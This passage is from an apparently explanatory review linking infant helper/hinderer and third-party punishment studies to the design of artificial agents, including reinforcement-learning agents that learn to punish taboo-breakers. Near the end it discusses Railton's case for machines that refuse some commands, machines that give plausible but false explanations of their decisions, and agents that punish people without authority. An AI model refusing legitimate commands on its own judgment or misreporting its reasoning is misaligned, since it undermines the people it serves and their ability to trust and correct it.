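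A very simple association machine can be built on this idea. Suppose a collision is worth −1 and a bounce +2, and after each scene the machine moves the character's stored value three-tenths of the way towards that scene's total. Each helper scene totals +1, so the helper's value rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Each hinderer scene totals −1, so the hinderer's value is −0.76 after four scenes. A neutral character that touches nobody stays at 0. Without representing any goals, the machine would choose the helper over the neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, as the infants did in 2007.

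Scarf and his co-authors tested both parts of the idea on ten-month-olds. To see whether infants dislike the collision, they removed the bounce and had eight infants choose between the helper and a neutral character. Seven chose the neutral character. To test the effect of the bounce, they showed three groups of 16 infants a climber that bounced in different places. When it bounced at the top after being helped, 12 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight infants chose each character.

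The groups were small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only departures in the predicted direction. Neither 7 of 8 nor 12 of 16 would be significant at the usual 5% level on the two-tailed tests that Hamlin and colleagues used. The reversal is more convincing than either count. If the position of the bounce made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 12 helper choices and 4 would occur in only about 1 in 80 such experiments.

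Scarf and colleagues also suggested that three-month-olds may enjoy the bounce less than older infants do, which would explain why they avoided the hinderer but did not prefer the helper to a neutral character. In the illustrative machine, lowering the bounce from +2 to +1 gives the helper a total of 0, level with the neutral character and above the hinderer, as observed. But choosing the value after seeing the results makes it easy to fit many patterns. Scarf and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, that other striking events might explain infants' choices in the box and ball scenes. In reply, Woo and colleagues point to the variety of scenes in which infants favour helpers and to the controls with inanimate objects.

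### Where the climber was looking

In 2012 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the New Zealand show had not made the climber's goal clear. The pupils of Scarf's climber were loose, not fixed to point uphill as in the 2007 study, so they slid down and the climber seemed to look downhill for much of the show. The climber moved up and down at the same fast speed, so its descents did not look like falls. It also kept climbing between the helper's pushes and started down before the hinderer touched it. An infant who could not tell what the climber wanted had no reason to regard either character as helpful, and might have chosen based on the bounce instead.

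In 2015 Hamlin tested this reply on infants of 6 to 11 months. She first showed each team's original videos on a television screen. 20 of 24 infants chose the helper with her own team's videos, but only 9 of 24 did with Scarf's, although the climber bounced at the top in both. This result is hard to reconcile with the association account, since Scarf's scene had produced 12 helper choices out of 16 when performed live in New Zealand. The comparison was also rough, because the videos differed in several ways at once. In Scarf's, the helper was always a red triangle, so the infants' feelings about the colour or shape could have influenced their choices.

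A second experiment used new videos that differed only in gaze and bouncing. In one version, the climber gazed uphill and did not bounce, and 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. In the other, the climber bounced at the top but its pupils were loose, and 12 of 25 chose the helper. A bounce was therefore neither necessary for the preference nor enough to produce it. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Across the two experiments, 34 infants dropped out of the versions with loose pupils and 19 dropped out of the versions with an uphill gaze.

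The illustrative association machine would not match the infants' choices in either group. With no bounce it would give the helper and the hinderer the same value, and with a bounce it would choose the helper. A different association machine could match both groups if it assigned positive value to any character that moves another in the direction the other is looking. It would need to track only eyes and movement. Hamlin's experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the bounce explanation than against cue-based explanations in general. The elephant result is harder to explain with any cue, because both elephants did the same thing.

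The results from the group shown the climber with loose pupils are also hard for inverse planning to explain. That climber still struggled up the slope, slowed down and fell back, which should have given a rational observer good evidence of its goal. Yet the infants showed no preference. Hamlin suggests that infants may take gaze as a stronger sign of a goal than movement. If so, a machine meant to reproduce their choices would have to weigh gaze and movement as infants do, even where that loses information.

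Inverse planning can account for Scarf's most striking result. An observer who cannot tell from the climber's eyes where it wants to go may treat a bounce as a sign of satisfaction. If, again as an illustration, a bounce at the bottom makes it four times as likely that the climber wanted to be there, the character that pushed it down in the worked example would be a helper with a probability of 65% and a hinderer with a probability of 16%. Infants who reached for that character would therefore be reaching for a probable helper. Bouncing in both places would give no evidence about the goal, and infants who saw this split evenly. However, the same reasoning predicts a preference for the helper when the climber has loose pupils and bounces at the top, and Hamlin's laboratory found no such preference.

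### Networks and imitation

A connectionist model is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It receives a description of a scene as a pattern of active units, produces an output, and learns by adjusting the connections to reduce its error. Nobody programs it with rules about goals. It can learn regularities much subtler than a link to one pleasant event, so it is a stronger candidate for the association account than a model that only records bumps and bounces.

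Benton and Lapan built a model of this kind in 2022 to reproduce the infants' choices without moral concepts. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues discuss it alongside a proposal by Elizabeth Spelke and Lindsey Powell that infants first see helping as imitation. A helper often repeats what the other character has been trying to do, such as by pushing up when the climber moves up or tugging at a lid that another puppet has tugged at. Infants who like imitators would choose the helper without understanding that anyone needed help.

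Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues reject the imitation proposal for two reasons. Infants have preferred helpers whose actions look nothing like those of the character they help, such as an elephant lifting a door for a lion that has been jumping. Infants have also distinguished between characters who act alike and differ only in what they know. Powell herself has since argued that infants may already think about helping in terms of costs and rewards.

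A network that reproduced the infants' choices would show that those choices can be made without moral concepts. It would not show that infants lack those concepts, just as the success of inverse planning does not show that infants calculate probabilities. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the network was trained. If the designer's description of the scene already marks one character as assisting another's action, the network does not have to work out the hard part itself. A network that learned from raw video would be a better test, and its task would be closer to what an artificial agent has to do.

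### Whether infants represent helping as such

The inverse planning account could be broadly right even if infants have a simpler concept of helping than adults do. In the adult concept, a helper aims to raise the utility of someone else's action. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues describe what an infant would need to share that concept.

One requirement is counterfactual reasoning, because the infant must compare how much effort the other character's action took with how much it would have taken without help. Infants are good at noticing when an agent takes a needlessly long route, but they could do that by comparing the route with a straight line. They could not use that comparison to judge how much harder the action would have been without the helper.

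Another is the ability to understand that one character's goal can be about another character's goal. Infants sometimes seem to interpret events more simply. When they see one character take an object from another, they treat the act as getting an object and appear to ignore what it means for the character that lost it.

The infant experiments have mostly used scenes in which the character fails until someone steps in. Infants could understand these scenes with the simpler idea that helping makes a goal possible. The maze scenes shown to adults included some in which the large agent only made the goal easier to reach. The two computational models differ in the same way. Ullman and colleagues define helping by the other agent's expected reward, which can rise or fall by degrees. The 2013 model gives the elephant the goal of bringing about whatever state the lion wants, and a state is either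 reached or not. So even if infants reason as the 2013 model does, their choices between the elephants do not show that they have the adult concept of helping.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues list some predictions that would test whether infants have the adult concept of helping. Infants who have it should tell a very helpful act from a slightly helpful one. They should also expect a helper not to act when doing so would save the other character no effort, and assume that helping took less effort than it saved. A 2020 study of adults by He and colleagues suggests how to test for this. Participants were most likely to see an ambiguous act as helping when it was an inefficient way for the actor to reach an object of its own and when it reduced the other's effort.

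### Scenes on which the two machines would differ

Hamlin's 2015 experiments did not include the scene that would most directly distinguish the two machines. In this scene, the climber gazes uphill, slows as it climbs and falls back, so its goal is plain. It sits still after the helper pushes it to the top, and bounces after the hinderer pushes it to the bottom. A machine that associates characters with bounces would choose the hinderer. A machine that infers goals would choose the helper, unless it treated the bounce as strong enough evidence that the climber had wanted to be at the bottom.

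Another way to separate the two explanations would be to change the climber's goal but keep the push the same. If the climber is struggling to get down to something at the foot of the hill, a push up hinders it, and a machine that infers goals should reverse its preference. A machine that counts bumps and bounces would not change its choice if the physical events stayed the same. But a machine that used a more elaborate cue, such as movement in the direction of the climber's gaze, would reverse its preference too, so researchers would also have to vary the means of helping. For example, a character could clear a boulder from a distant part of the path without touching or moving the climber.

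Cues can also be misleading about a character's goal. In an example from Baker (2008), an agent trying to avoid another is trapped in a corner, and its only way out leads straight past the other agent. A machine that treats movement towards someone as a sign of attraction would mistake this avoidance for attraction. A machine that plans in reverse would take into account that the agent has no other exit.

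In everyday use, an association machine would give value to any character that merely turns up whenever something good happens, so an agent could win the machine's favour just by appearing at the right times. In the worked example, a goal-inference machine gives a character that does nothing an 86% chance of being neutral. But all its judgments depend on the goal it has inferred. If it is wrong about what the climber wants, it will take the helper for a hinderer, and further pushes will make it more confident in the mistake.

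Inverse planning also disagrees with people about some scenes. In one of the maze animations, the small agent was almost at the flower when the large agent pushed it one step closer and went off to the tree. The adults took this as strong evidence of helping. It was not strong evidence under the model, because the small agent was about to reach the flower anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that their helper acts only if the other agent has some chance of a worthwhile reward, whereas people often help others towards goals they are very unlikely to reach. They suggest making the helper's utility depend on the other agent's longer-term prospects as well as its immediate reward. A machine that used the 2009 model unchanged would give no credit for small courtesies or for help with a hopeless task.

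## Third-party punishment in infants and in trained agents

Third-party punishment means punishing someone for harming another person. A machine that always favoured helpers over hinderers would treat every punisher as a hinderer, because punishment makes its target worse off. To favour a punisher, it would also have to take into account what the target did earlier. By eight months, infants seem to do this when they choose between puppets. The evidence that they will punish anyone themselves is much weaker.

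### Taking the ball from a hinderer

Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011) combined the box scene and the ball scene into one puppet show in *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*. National Geographic describes the show in *Infants prefer a nasty moose if it punishes an unhelpful elephant*. One elephant helped a duck open the box, and a second elephant slammed the lid shut. One of the elephants then dropped the ball, which one moose gave back and another took away. Finally, the infant chose between the two moose.

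More than three-quarters of the five-month-olds chose the giver, regardless of which elephant had dropped the ball. Most of the eight-month-olds chose the giver when the helpful elephant had dropped it and the taker when the unhelpful one had dropped it.

A baby could produce the older infants' pattern just by matching bad with bad. The unhelpful elephant had appeared in an unpleasant scene, so the unpleasant moose might seem to go with it. To test this, the researchers had the duck drop the ball after an elephant had slammed the lid on it. The duck had also been in an unpleasant scene, but as the victim.

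| Who dropped the ball | "Helping is always good" predicts | Matching bad with bad predicts | Eight-month-olds preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful elephant | Giver | Giver | Giver |
| Unhelpful elephant | Giver | Taker | Taker |
| Duck that an elephant had hindered | Giver | Taker | Giver |

Neither simple rule fits all three rows. A rule that does fit multiplies the effect of the act on its target (+1 for giving, −1 for taking) by the infant's opinion of the target. Taking from a disliked elephant then scores (−1) × (−1) = +1. This rule could be written in one line of code, but the agent would need to remember an opinion of the target that it had already formed.

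An infant who dislikes the unhelpful elephant puppet may warm to whoever treats it badly, without judging that it deserves the treatment. Hamlin (2014), in *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants*, mentions the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Infants' bias against dissimilar others suggests that they can dislike a puppet that has done nothing wrong. This experiment could not distinguish approval of punishment from enjoyment of an enemy's bad luck.

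The groups were also small. The study tested 64 infants, so each group had 16 if the researchers divided them evenly by age and by elephant.

### Why the younger babies differed

Hamlin considered two explanations for the change between five and eight months. Babies might begin with a rigid rule that helping is good and later learn exceptions. Or the younger babies might already have had the flexible rule but lost track of the story, which had five characters and two kinds of scene and showed each event only once.

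Hamlin repeated the procedure with 55 infants averaging four and a half months, but let them watch the box scenes until they habituated. The puppeteer and the observer then swapped places, so that the person performing the ball scenes did not know how the target puppet had behaved earlier. These infants reached for the giver when the target had helped and for the taker when it had hindered, as the eight-month-olds had in 2011. Hamlin concluded that memory and processing speed had limited the younger infants in the earlier study.

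She had planned to test 32 infants in each of the two groups but stopped at 28 and 27 to meet a journal deadline. She excluded another 22, mostly because they became fussy. If the result is right, an agent could also fail a task like this because of poor memory. A tester would have to check that the agent can identify who slammed the lid before concluding that it ignores past conduct.

### Toddlers and treats

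National Geographic reports that the 2011 study also tested 32 toddlers, aged 19 to 23 months, who watched the show with dogs in place of the elephants. They mostly chose the helpful dog when the experimenter asked them to give a treat to one of the dogs, and the unhelpful dog when she asked them to take a treat away.

The experimenter asked the toddlers to take a treat, so they decided only which dog would lose one. A toddler who would never take a treat unprompted still had to pick a dog, and could pick the one they liked less without wanting to punish it. The result therefore does not show that toddlers are willing to punish, although later papers cite it as evidence that they are.

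In *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* (Meristo and Surian, 2014), ten-month-olds saw one character divide goods equally and another give everything to one recipient. A third character then hit or robbed one of the two distributors. The infants looked longer when the victim was the unfair distributor, so they had noticed how it divided the goods. But if longer looking means surprise, they had not expected anyone to punish it.

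### A stone that falls where the baby looks

Eight-month-olds cannot easily harm anyone physically in a laboratory, so Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, let them harm shapes on a screen by looking at them. Each infant sat on its mother's lap about 60 centimetres from the screen while an eye tracker followed its gaze. When the infant looked at a shape for half a second, a stone fell and crushed that shape.

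The infants first practised on plain circles for ten trials. They then had ten trials with two coloured shapes that had eyes, to measure how often they looked at each shape before they knew anything about either. Next, they watched a 20-second film three times, in which one shape chased and hit the other, and then had ten more trials with the stone. If infants want to punish the aggressor, they should look at it more often after the film than before.

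In the first experiment, with 24 infants, they did. The researchers considered the evidence too weak to settle the matter, and later repeated the experiment with 24 new infants, which gave a similar result and much stronger evidence.

### How strong the evidence was

Like the study with the lion puppet, this one used Bayes factors to compare the hypothesis that the film changed how often infants looked at the aggressor with the hypothesis that it did not. A factor above 1 favours a change, and a factor of 0.25 favours no change by four to one.

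Readers can update their belief in a hypothesis by multiplying their prior odds by the Bayes factor. The first experiment gave a factor of 2.5, which should move a reader who thought a change 50% likely to about 71%, and one who thought it 10% likely to about 22%. The repeat experiment gave 24.4, which alone would move the same two readers to about 96% and 73%. By a common convention, factors from 1 to 3 count as "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and 10 to 30 as strong.

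The Bayes factor also depends on how large a change the hypothesis predicts. A moderate effect gives less support to a hypothesis that treats very large effects as likely. Kanakogi and colleagues therefore recalculated the factor under a range of assumptions about effect size. The evidence from the first experiment stayed anecdotal, while the evidence from the repeat experiment favoured a change under most of the assumptions.

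The researchers used odds ratios to measure the size of the effect, which can be small even when the Bayes factor is large. In the first experiment, the odds that an infant would look at the aggressor rather than the victim were 2.1 times as high after the film as before it. In the repeat, they were 2.4 times as high. An infant who had divided its looks evenly before the film would then look at the aggressor about seven times in ten. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 1.1 to 4.2 in the first experiment and 1.4 to 4.2 in the repeat.

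### The three controls

Infants might look more at the aggressor for reasons unrelated to punishment. The researchers ran three further experiments, each with 24 new infants and one element of the original experiment removed.

| Experiment | What was different | Bayes factor for a change in looking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original version | 2.47 |
| 2 | The falling object landed softly | 0.27 |
| 3 | Half the time, the stone hit the shape the infant was not looking at | 0.25 |
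| 4 | The shapes looked lifeless | 0.60 |
| 5 | Repeat of the original | 24.36 |

Infants did not look at the aggressor more in Experiment 2, where their gaze did it little harm. This suggests that they do not look at the aggressor simply because they find it more interesting. Experiment 3 took away their control over the stone to test whether they look at the aggressor because they expect something bad to happen to it. Again, their looking did not change.

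Experiment 4 tested whether babies react to collisions as unpleasant physical events, a suspicion also raised in the dispute over the hill show. The researchers split up the shapes' eyes, stopped the shapes from moving by themselves and made them rigid on impact. The infants did not clearly look more at the shape that caused the collisions, but the Bayes factor of 0.60 is only anecdotal evidence for "no change", favouring it by about 1.7 to 1.

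### How far the controls support punishment

An effect can appear in one experiment and not in another by chance, so Kanakogi and colleagues compared the size of the change across all five experiments. The change was reliably larger in both the original and the repeat than in Experiment 3, where infants had no control over the stone. Only the repeat showed a reliably larger change than the soft-landing experiment, and that difference was barely reliable. Neither showed a reliably larger change than the experiment with lifeless shapes.

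There is therefore fairly good evidence that infants were using their gaze to make something happen, but weaker evidence that they were targeting a wrongdoer. They may have wanted to drop the stone on whichever shape had been doing the bumping, alive or not. The researchers suggest that some infants still saw the lifeless shapes as alive, because these seemed to move partly on their own. That could be so, but it would mean the control did not remove the impression of life that it was meant to remove.

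They also raise the possibility that infants who expect equal treatment thought it was the other shape's turn to be squashed, since the victim had been squashed in the film. They consider punishment more plausible because earlier studies found that infants dislike aggressors and favour characters who interfere with them. They leave open whether the infants knew they were punishing anyone.

The samples were too small for the comparisons the researchers made. They later simulated their design, using the effect size they had expected from a meta-analysis of infants' preferences, and found that a sample of 24 infants would often miss a real effect. The lack of an effect in the controls is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the effect estimates from the two successful experiments may be too high.

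They also excluded 64 of the 184 infants they tested, about half of them because they almost always looked to one side. The test for this bias used only trials from before the film, so an infant's reaction to the aggression could not affect the result.

The same team ran the repeat experiment, and no independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. One is especially needed because 37 laboratories found no preference for helpers in the hill show, which had a much longer record of success.

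### Is the wish to punish learned?

Osaka University's *Are we born with a moral compass?*, a press release about the study, suggests that the motive to punish "might be intrinsic as opposed to learned." The paper calls intrinsic motives probable and says that the tendency may have evolved only in humans. But the experiments tested only eight-month-olds and did not vary what the infants had experienced, and infants of that age have had time to learn a good deal about being bumped and what happens afterwards.

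Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the broader theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for dealing with social rules. She proposes a cultural account that starts from people's behaviour in complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. On such an account, explaining early punishment would require looking at the child's surroundings as well as its genes. The gaze experiments do not show which account is right, and they give builders no reason to think that a tendency to punish must be in place before training starts.

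### Paying to punish

The infants lost nothing by dropping the stone, but punishers outside the laboratory usually do lose something. This puzzles biologists because everyone gains when somebody deters a cheat, but only the punisher bears the loss. Kanakogi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that by about age six children will give up some of their own resources to punish someone who has treated another child unfairly.

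Besides any material loss, punishers risk retaliation from the offender and the loss of a valuable relationship, according to *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Children’s Third-Party Punishment*. The study tested 123 children aged 5 to 11 in Colombia and Spain, who believed they were punishing real offences. On average, they did not much enjoy punishing and had not expected to. Adults, by contrast, tend to predict that punishing will make them feel better than it does. Children punish anyway, which suggests that they have some other motive, such as a sense of duty to the victim.

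The same study found that, from about the age of seven, children punished someone who had tried and failed to do wrong more harshly than someone who had done wrong by accident. Earlier behavioural studies had put the start of this pattern in late adolescence. Even age seven is more than six years after infants begin to prefer a puppet that tried to help over one that tried to hinder. If the infant findings are right, liking someone for their good intentions and adjusting a punishment to someone's bad ones are separate abilities, and a system that passed a test of the first could still punish accidents.

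Children often prefer helping the victim to punishing the offender. When young children can either take a stolen item away from the thief or return it to the victim, they tend to return it. In another study, primary-school children said they enjoyed compensating victims more than punishing offenders.

### What a punishing agent has to do

To punish a wrongdoer, an artificial agent must detect that someone has broken a rule and identify who did it. It must then impose a sanction, something the offender would rather avoid. It also needs a reason to do this when sanctioning takes time or resources that it could use for its own goals.

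The infants in the gaze experiments had to detect the aggression and identify the aggressor themselves, because the film did not label the aggressor. The equipment then let them punish easily and without loss to themselves. In the main experiment on artificial agents, the setup detected and identified offenders for the agents, but punishing was difficult and involved a loss to the punisher.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) put eight agents at a time into a two-dimensional world full of berries. Each agent had its own neural network, received only the pixels around it as input, and learned by reinforcement. It started with no concept of a rule or a punishment, and had to learn even how to move towards a berry.

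Eating a berry earned an agent 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating one, the agent earned only 1 point from each further berry. The delay makes the poison hard to discover (a credit assignment problem), because by then the agent has eaten many other berries that could have caused the drop in points.

The agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and its target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

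- With no rules, using the beam never paid.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the eyes of the other agents, though it could not see this itself. Hitting a marked agent earned the punisher 15 points instead of costing 20.
- With two taboos, eating a certain harmless berry led to the same mark. The researchers call this a "silly rule".

With these payoffs, agents do better to obey a taboo once enforcement is reliable. A forbidden berry brings 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so an agent gains on average from eating one only if the chance of punishment is below about 11%, even ignoring the poison. Each punishment gives the punisher 15 points and takes 35 from the offender, a net loss of 20 for the group, so punishment can benefit the group only by preventing later poisonings.

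### Why a pointless taboo helped

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when a taboo forbade eating them, because punishment then followed soon after they ate one. After the early stage of learning, groups with a taboo earned more total reward than groups without one, even after subtracting all the reward lost through punishment.

Surprisingly, the groups that also enforced the pointless taboo, punishing the eating of a harmless berry, earned the most for a while in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found an advantage for these groups in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The advantage in the fourth and fifth remained statistically significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

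They explain the effect of a second taboo by the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped hitting innocent neighbours, which only lost them points. Next they became better at catching marked ones. They started to avoid forbidden berries only after that, because until then breaking a taboo had often gone unpunished. A second taboo meant more offenders early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing.

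Differences between groups fit this account, though not uniformly. Among the 15 groups with one taboo, those that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance. Because agents in a group affect one another, the researchers also tested each agent alone, with one object in an otherwise empty room. Agents trained with two taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished a marked agent more readily than agents trained with one.

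The agents learned how to punish, which included chasing an offender and aiming the beam. They did not learn which acts were wrong or work out who had committed them, because the environment was programmed with both and never marked the wrong agent. They also did not learn to make sacrifices for others, as a six-year-old does when giving something up to punish a cheat, because hitting a marked agent increased their own reward.

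A taboo on a harmless berry worked as well for enforcement as a taboo on a poisonous one. Köster and colleagues regard punishing as a general skill that carries over from one norm to another, whereas obeying a norm requires learning to recognise that particular offence. This is convenient for developers, because an agent that has learned to enforce one rule will need little retraining to enforce another. It is also worrying, because whoever controls the marks that identify offenders decides whom the agent attacks.

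### Learning norms without punishment

Agents can also learn rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), each agent pursues its own goals, watches the others and infers which rules they seem to be following. Newcomers quickly learned the norms of experienced agents, and the norms persisted as agents joined and left the population. Agents also converged on shared norms when they started with none.

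This method resembles inverse planning, but the observer infers a rule that many agents share instead of one agent's goal. It also separates knowing a norm from having a motive to follow it, and the experiments tested only the knowledge. An agent that does not value compliance for its own sake might know the rule exactly and break it whenever doing so benefited it. The paper suggests that such an agent could learn to expect punishment and comply for that reason.

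So agents already disposed to follow norms may not need sanctions to learn them, but sanctions may be useful where some agents lack that disposition. In the berry experiment, the agents had no such disposition and could not discover the harm for themselves.

### The case for machines that punish

Hamlin's argument that cooperation depends on punishing cheats also applies to artificial agents that trade, share equipment or divide up work. If the others always helped and never responded to cheating, an agent that cheated would do best, and training that rewards success would produce more cheats.

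Punishment also teaches agents what they did wrong. In the berry world, it was quick and fairly certain, so offenders learned from it much sooner than they could have from the poison. Sanctions don't have to be violent for this to work. Köster and colleagues note that their beam could stand for criticism, mockery or informing an agent that it has broken a norm. A warning, a lower reputation score or a temporary refusal to trade would also count.

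However, the berry experiment shows only that punishment can help under favourable conditions. Only one offence mattered, every agent could see who had committed it, and enforcement was the only way to learn about the poison. An engineer who knew that pink berries were poisonous could have told the agents or fenced off the berries instead.

### Errors, feuds and authority

The most immediate objection is that agents will sometimes punish the innocent. Suppose one act in 100 breaks a rule, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of offences and 95% of innocent acts. Out of 10,000 acts, it will catch 95 of the 100 offences but also flag 495 of the 9,900 innocent acts. About five out of six punishments would then fall on agents that had done nothing wrong, and that proportion rises as offences become rarer. In the berry world, the marks were always accurate, and agents that punished the innocent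 lost points until they stopped. An agent that relied on its own judgment of what others intended would have no such marks, and might never find out that it had been wrong.

Punishment can also set off further punishment. For example, three agents might each punish anyone they see harming another. The first sees a theft and punishes the thief. The second arrives late, sees only the punishment, takes it for an attack and punishes the first. The third then does the same to the second. Each follows its rule correctly on the evidence it has. The five-month-olds' rule, that harming is always bad, would produce such a chain every time. The eight-month-olds' rule avoids it, but only for observers who saw the original offence. People face the same danger, which is why fear of retaliation is one of the drawbacks of punishing. Köster's agents largely avoided it because using the beam did not mark the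 user as an offender, and an agent that hit back at an unmarked agent lost 20 points.

How an agent is rewarded for punishing also matters. An agent that earns 15 points for every offender it hits gains from other agents' offences, so it has no reason to prevent them. It would earn more by waiting beside the pink berries than by warning others away. Children who punish even though they dislike it don't have this incentive. A designer could remove it by making punishment reduce the punisher's own reward, but would then have to supply another motive strong enough to outweigh that loss.

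Even an agent that made no mistakes would need some authority to punish. Köster and colleagues compare their environment to medieval Iceland, where a public official could declare acts unlawful and citizens' juries could declare people outlaws. Private citizens then enforced these decisions with the community's permission. In the berry world, the designers played the official's part. People who deal with a commercial robot or software assistant usually haven't given it permission to punish. They have not agreed to its rules and may have no way to appeal. Even if an eight-month-old would drop a stone on an aggressor, that would not give an artificial agent this permission.

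### Detecting wrongdoing without punishing it

A builder can choose a less ambitious design in which the agent detects wrongdoing and identifies who is responsible, but leaves any punishment to someone else. The agent could report what it saw, decline to work with the offender or help the victim. Children also tell on wrongdoers, avoid them and return stolen goods.

This also fits the infant evidence better. The choice experiments bear on whether babies keep track of who did what to whom, and only the gaze experiments suggest that babies act on this by doing harm. In a test based on the moose show, an agent would have to tell a deserved loss from an undeserved one, with the hindered duck as a control. In a test based on the gaze experiments, it would have to pick out the aggressor, with a collision between lifeless objects included to check that it was not picking whatever moved first.

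Detection doesn't remove the problem of error, because someone may act on a false report. With the illustrative figures above, a reviewer would receive 590 reports, of which 495 would be mistaken. But a person can look into a report before anyone suffers for it. Refusing to cooperate falls between detection and punishment, since an agent that every other agent avoids has in effect been punished. A builder who wants only detection would therefore have to limit how the agent acts on its opinion of others, including whom it chooses to work with.

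## Proposals to model machine morality on development, and the first trained agents

The main proposals for modelling machine morality on children draw more on how children learn and behave than on the idea of an innate moral core. Philosophers argued that a machine should acquire moral understanding from experience, as a child does. Researchers then turned toddlers' readiness to help into a test and trained three agents to take it. The agents either helped a partner or failed to, but none had to judge a helper or a hinderer. The experiment therefore concerns what Hamlin calls moral goodness, not moral evaluation, which the puppet shows were meant to reveal.

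### Morality as something a machine learns

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks how machines that drive cars or care for people at home could become sensitive to ethical concerns. By this he means reliably detecting the ethically relevant features of a situation and responding to them appropriately. He doesn't think this requires feelings. A machine could infer what people want from their behaviour, and give their goals some weight when it compares possible actions.

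Railton doubts that engineers can achieve this by writing principles into a machine, because philosophers still disagree about which principles are fundamental, and applying any principle takes knowledge that the principle doesn't contain, such as what counts as a harm in a particular case. He also rejects the idea that machines should simply align with the values of the people around them, because children do not. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it unduly harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. Railton wants machines to be able to refuse some commands on similar grounds.

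His alternative starts with a lot of experience and a few simple dispositions, including curiosity, trust by default and cooperation by default. An infant has to rely on its eyes and memory before it has any evidence that they are reliable, because all such evidence would have to come through them. Similarly, an infant who trusted nobody until they had proved trustworthy would miss the exchanges in which they could prove it. Bad experiences make this trust more selective over time. Cooperation also adapts to experience, with the infant making the first friendly move and then adjusting to the response.

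Woo and colleagues argue that infants are too young to have worked out moral norms for themselves. Railton thinks this kind of argument underestimates infants' experience and their ability to learn. Infants watch and listen for thousands of hours, constantly predicting what will happen next. Machine-learning systems have learned much of the structure of language from text without a built-in grammar, and he suggests a learner could pick up the moral structure of social life in a similar way.

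The analogy with language is incomplete because a system that gets better at predicting people may only become better at manipulating them, whereas predicting speech also improves a system's own speech. Railton responds that machines should learn as apprentices and partners, in tasks where cooperation continues only if they treat others acceptably. This gives a machine a reason to behave well for as long as it needs its partners. He believes that even a superintelligent machine would value people more as partners than as subordinates, but admits that this is speculation.

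He also hopes that morality will be hard to remove from a machine that learned it this way, because the same abilities would support its general intelligence. He cites research linking psychopathy to poor attention, weak impulse control and a poor grasp of likely future harms. But he grants that people with Machiavellian personalities can be intelligent and do well by exploiting others. He replies that no known human community consists mostly of such people, and that the most successful communities are the least Machiavellian. This is a good argument about communities, but it does not rule out a single capable machine that exploits a community of cooperators.

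Railton's classroom polls suggest that adults still rely heavily on judgments of character. He asked his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. About 80% would divert it to a side track where it would kill one person, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. He then asked how they would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most said diverting the trolley would not change their trust in the roommate, while 70% to 80% said they would trust the roommate less for pushing the man. He suspects that students judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. The polls were informal and had no controls, and he calls them only suggestive. If he is right, a machine would need a model of people's characters even to judge single acts as people do.

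### Copying people, faults included

In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling consider whether a machine should reason about morality as people do. They start from a 2017 article in which Brenden Lake and colleagues argue that human-like machines need causal models of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and a way to reuse what they have learned in new tasks. Burr and Keeling apply this argument to moral reasoning. They assume that moral concepts grow out of innate evaluative tendencies, such as a dislike of unfairness, so their view is closer to the moral core hypothesis than Railton's is. They also think that moral concepts depend on intuitive psychology. For example, people blame only those they believe capable of intending an act and foreseeing its effects.

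Burr and Keeling discuss two ways of learning at length. A model-free learner finds out by trial and error which actions are rewarded in which situations, and repeats them. It acts quickly but adapts poorly when the situation changes. A model-based learner predicts what each action would lead to, which is slower but more flexible. People seem to use both. Burr and Keeling compare model-free learning to quick emotional reactions and model-based learning to deliberation, though they warn that the match is inexact. On this view, a machine could handle routine cases by habit and deliberate when acting from habit is likely to be a mistake.

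A machine that copied human reasoning would copy its mistakes too. People are more easily moved to help someone suffering nearby than someone on the other side of the world, though distance seems morally irrelevant. They also favour their own group. Railton describes the same tendency in children, who come to prefer what is familiar and later the people they see as members of their group, so a machine raised like a child could acquire it too. Burr and Keeling see no reason to reproduce such faults deliberately. But building an ideal reasoner would require a settled view of ideal moral reasoning, and principles that work well in familiar cases often give strange results in new ones.

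According to Burr and Keeling, one practical advantage of human-like reasoning is that people could understand a machine that explained its decisions in terms of beliefs, intentions and foreseeable consequences. This would help only if the explanation matched how the machine had decided, but a machine could learn to give plausible intentions for decisions it had made in some other way.

They also point out that a machine does not have to contain all of its morality. Laws and institutions guide people's behaviour without requiring each person to work out the reasons. A car, for example, can stop at a red light because the law requires it. Relying on such rules would leave the machine less to learn, though it would still need to handle cases that no law covers.

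### Breaking moral cognition into testable parts

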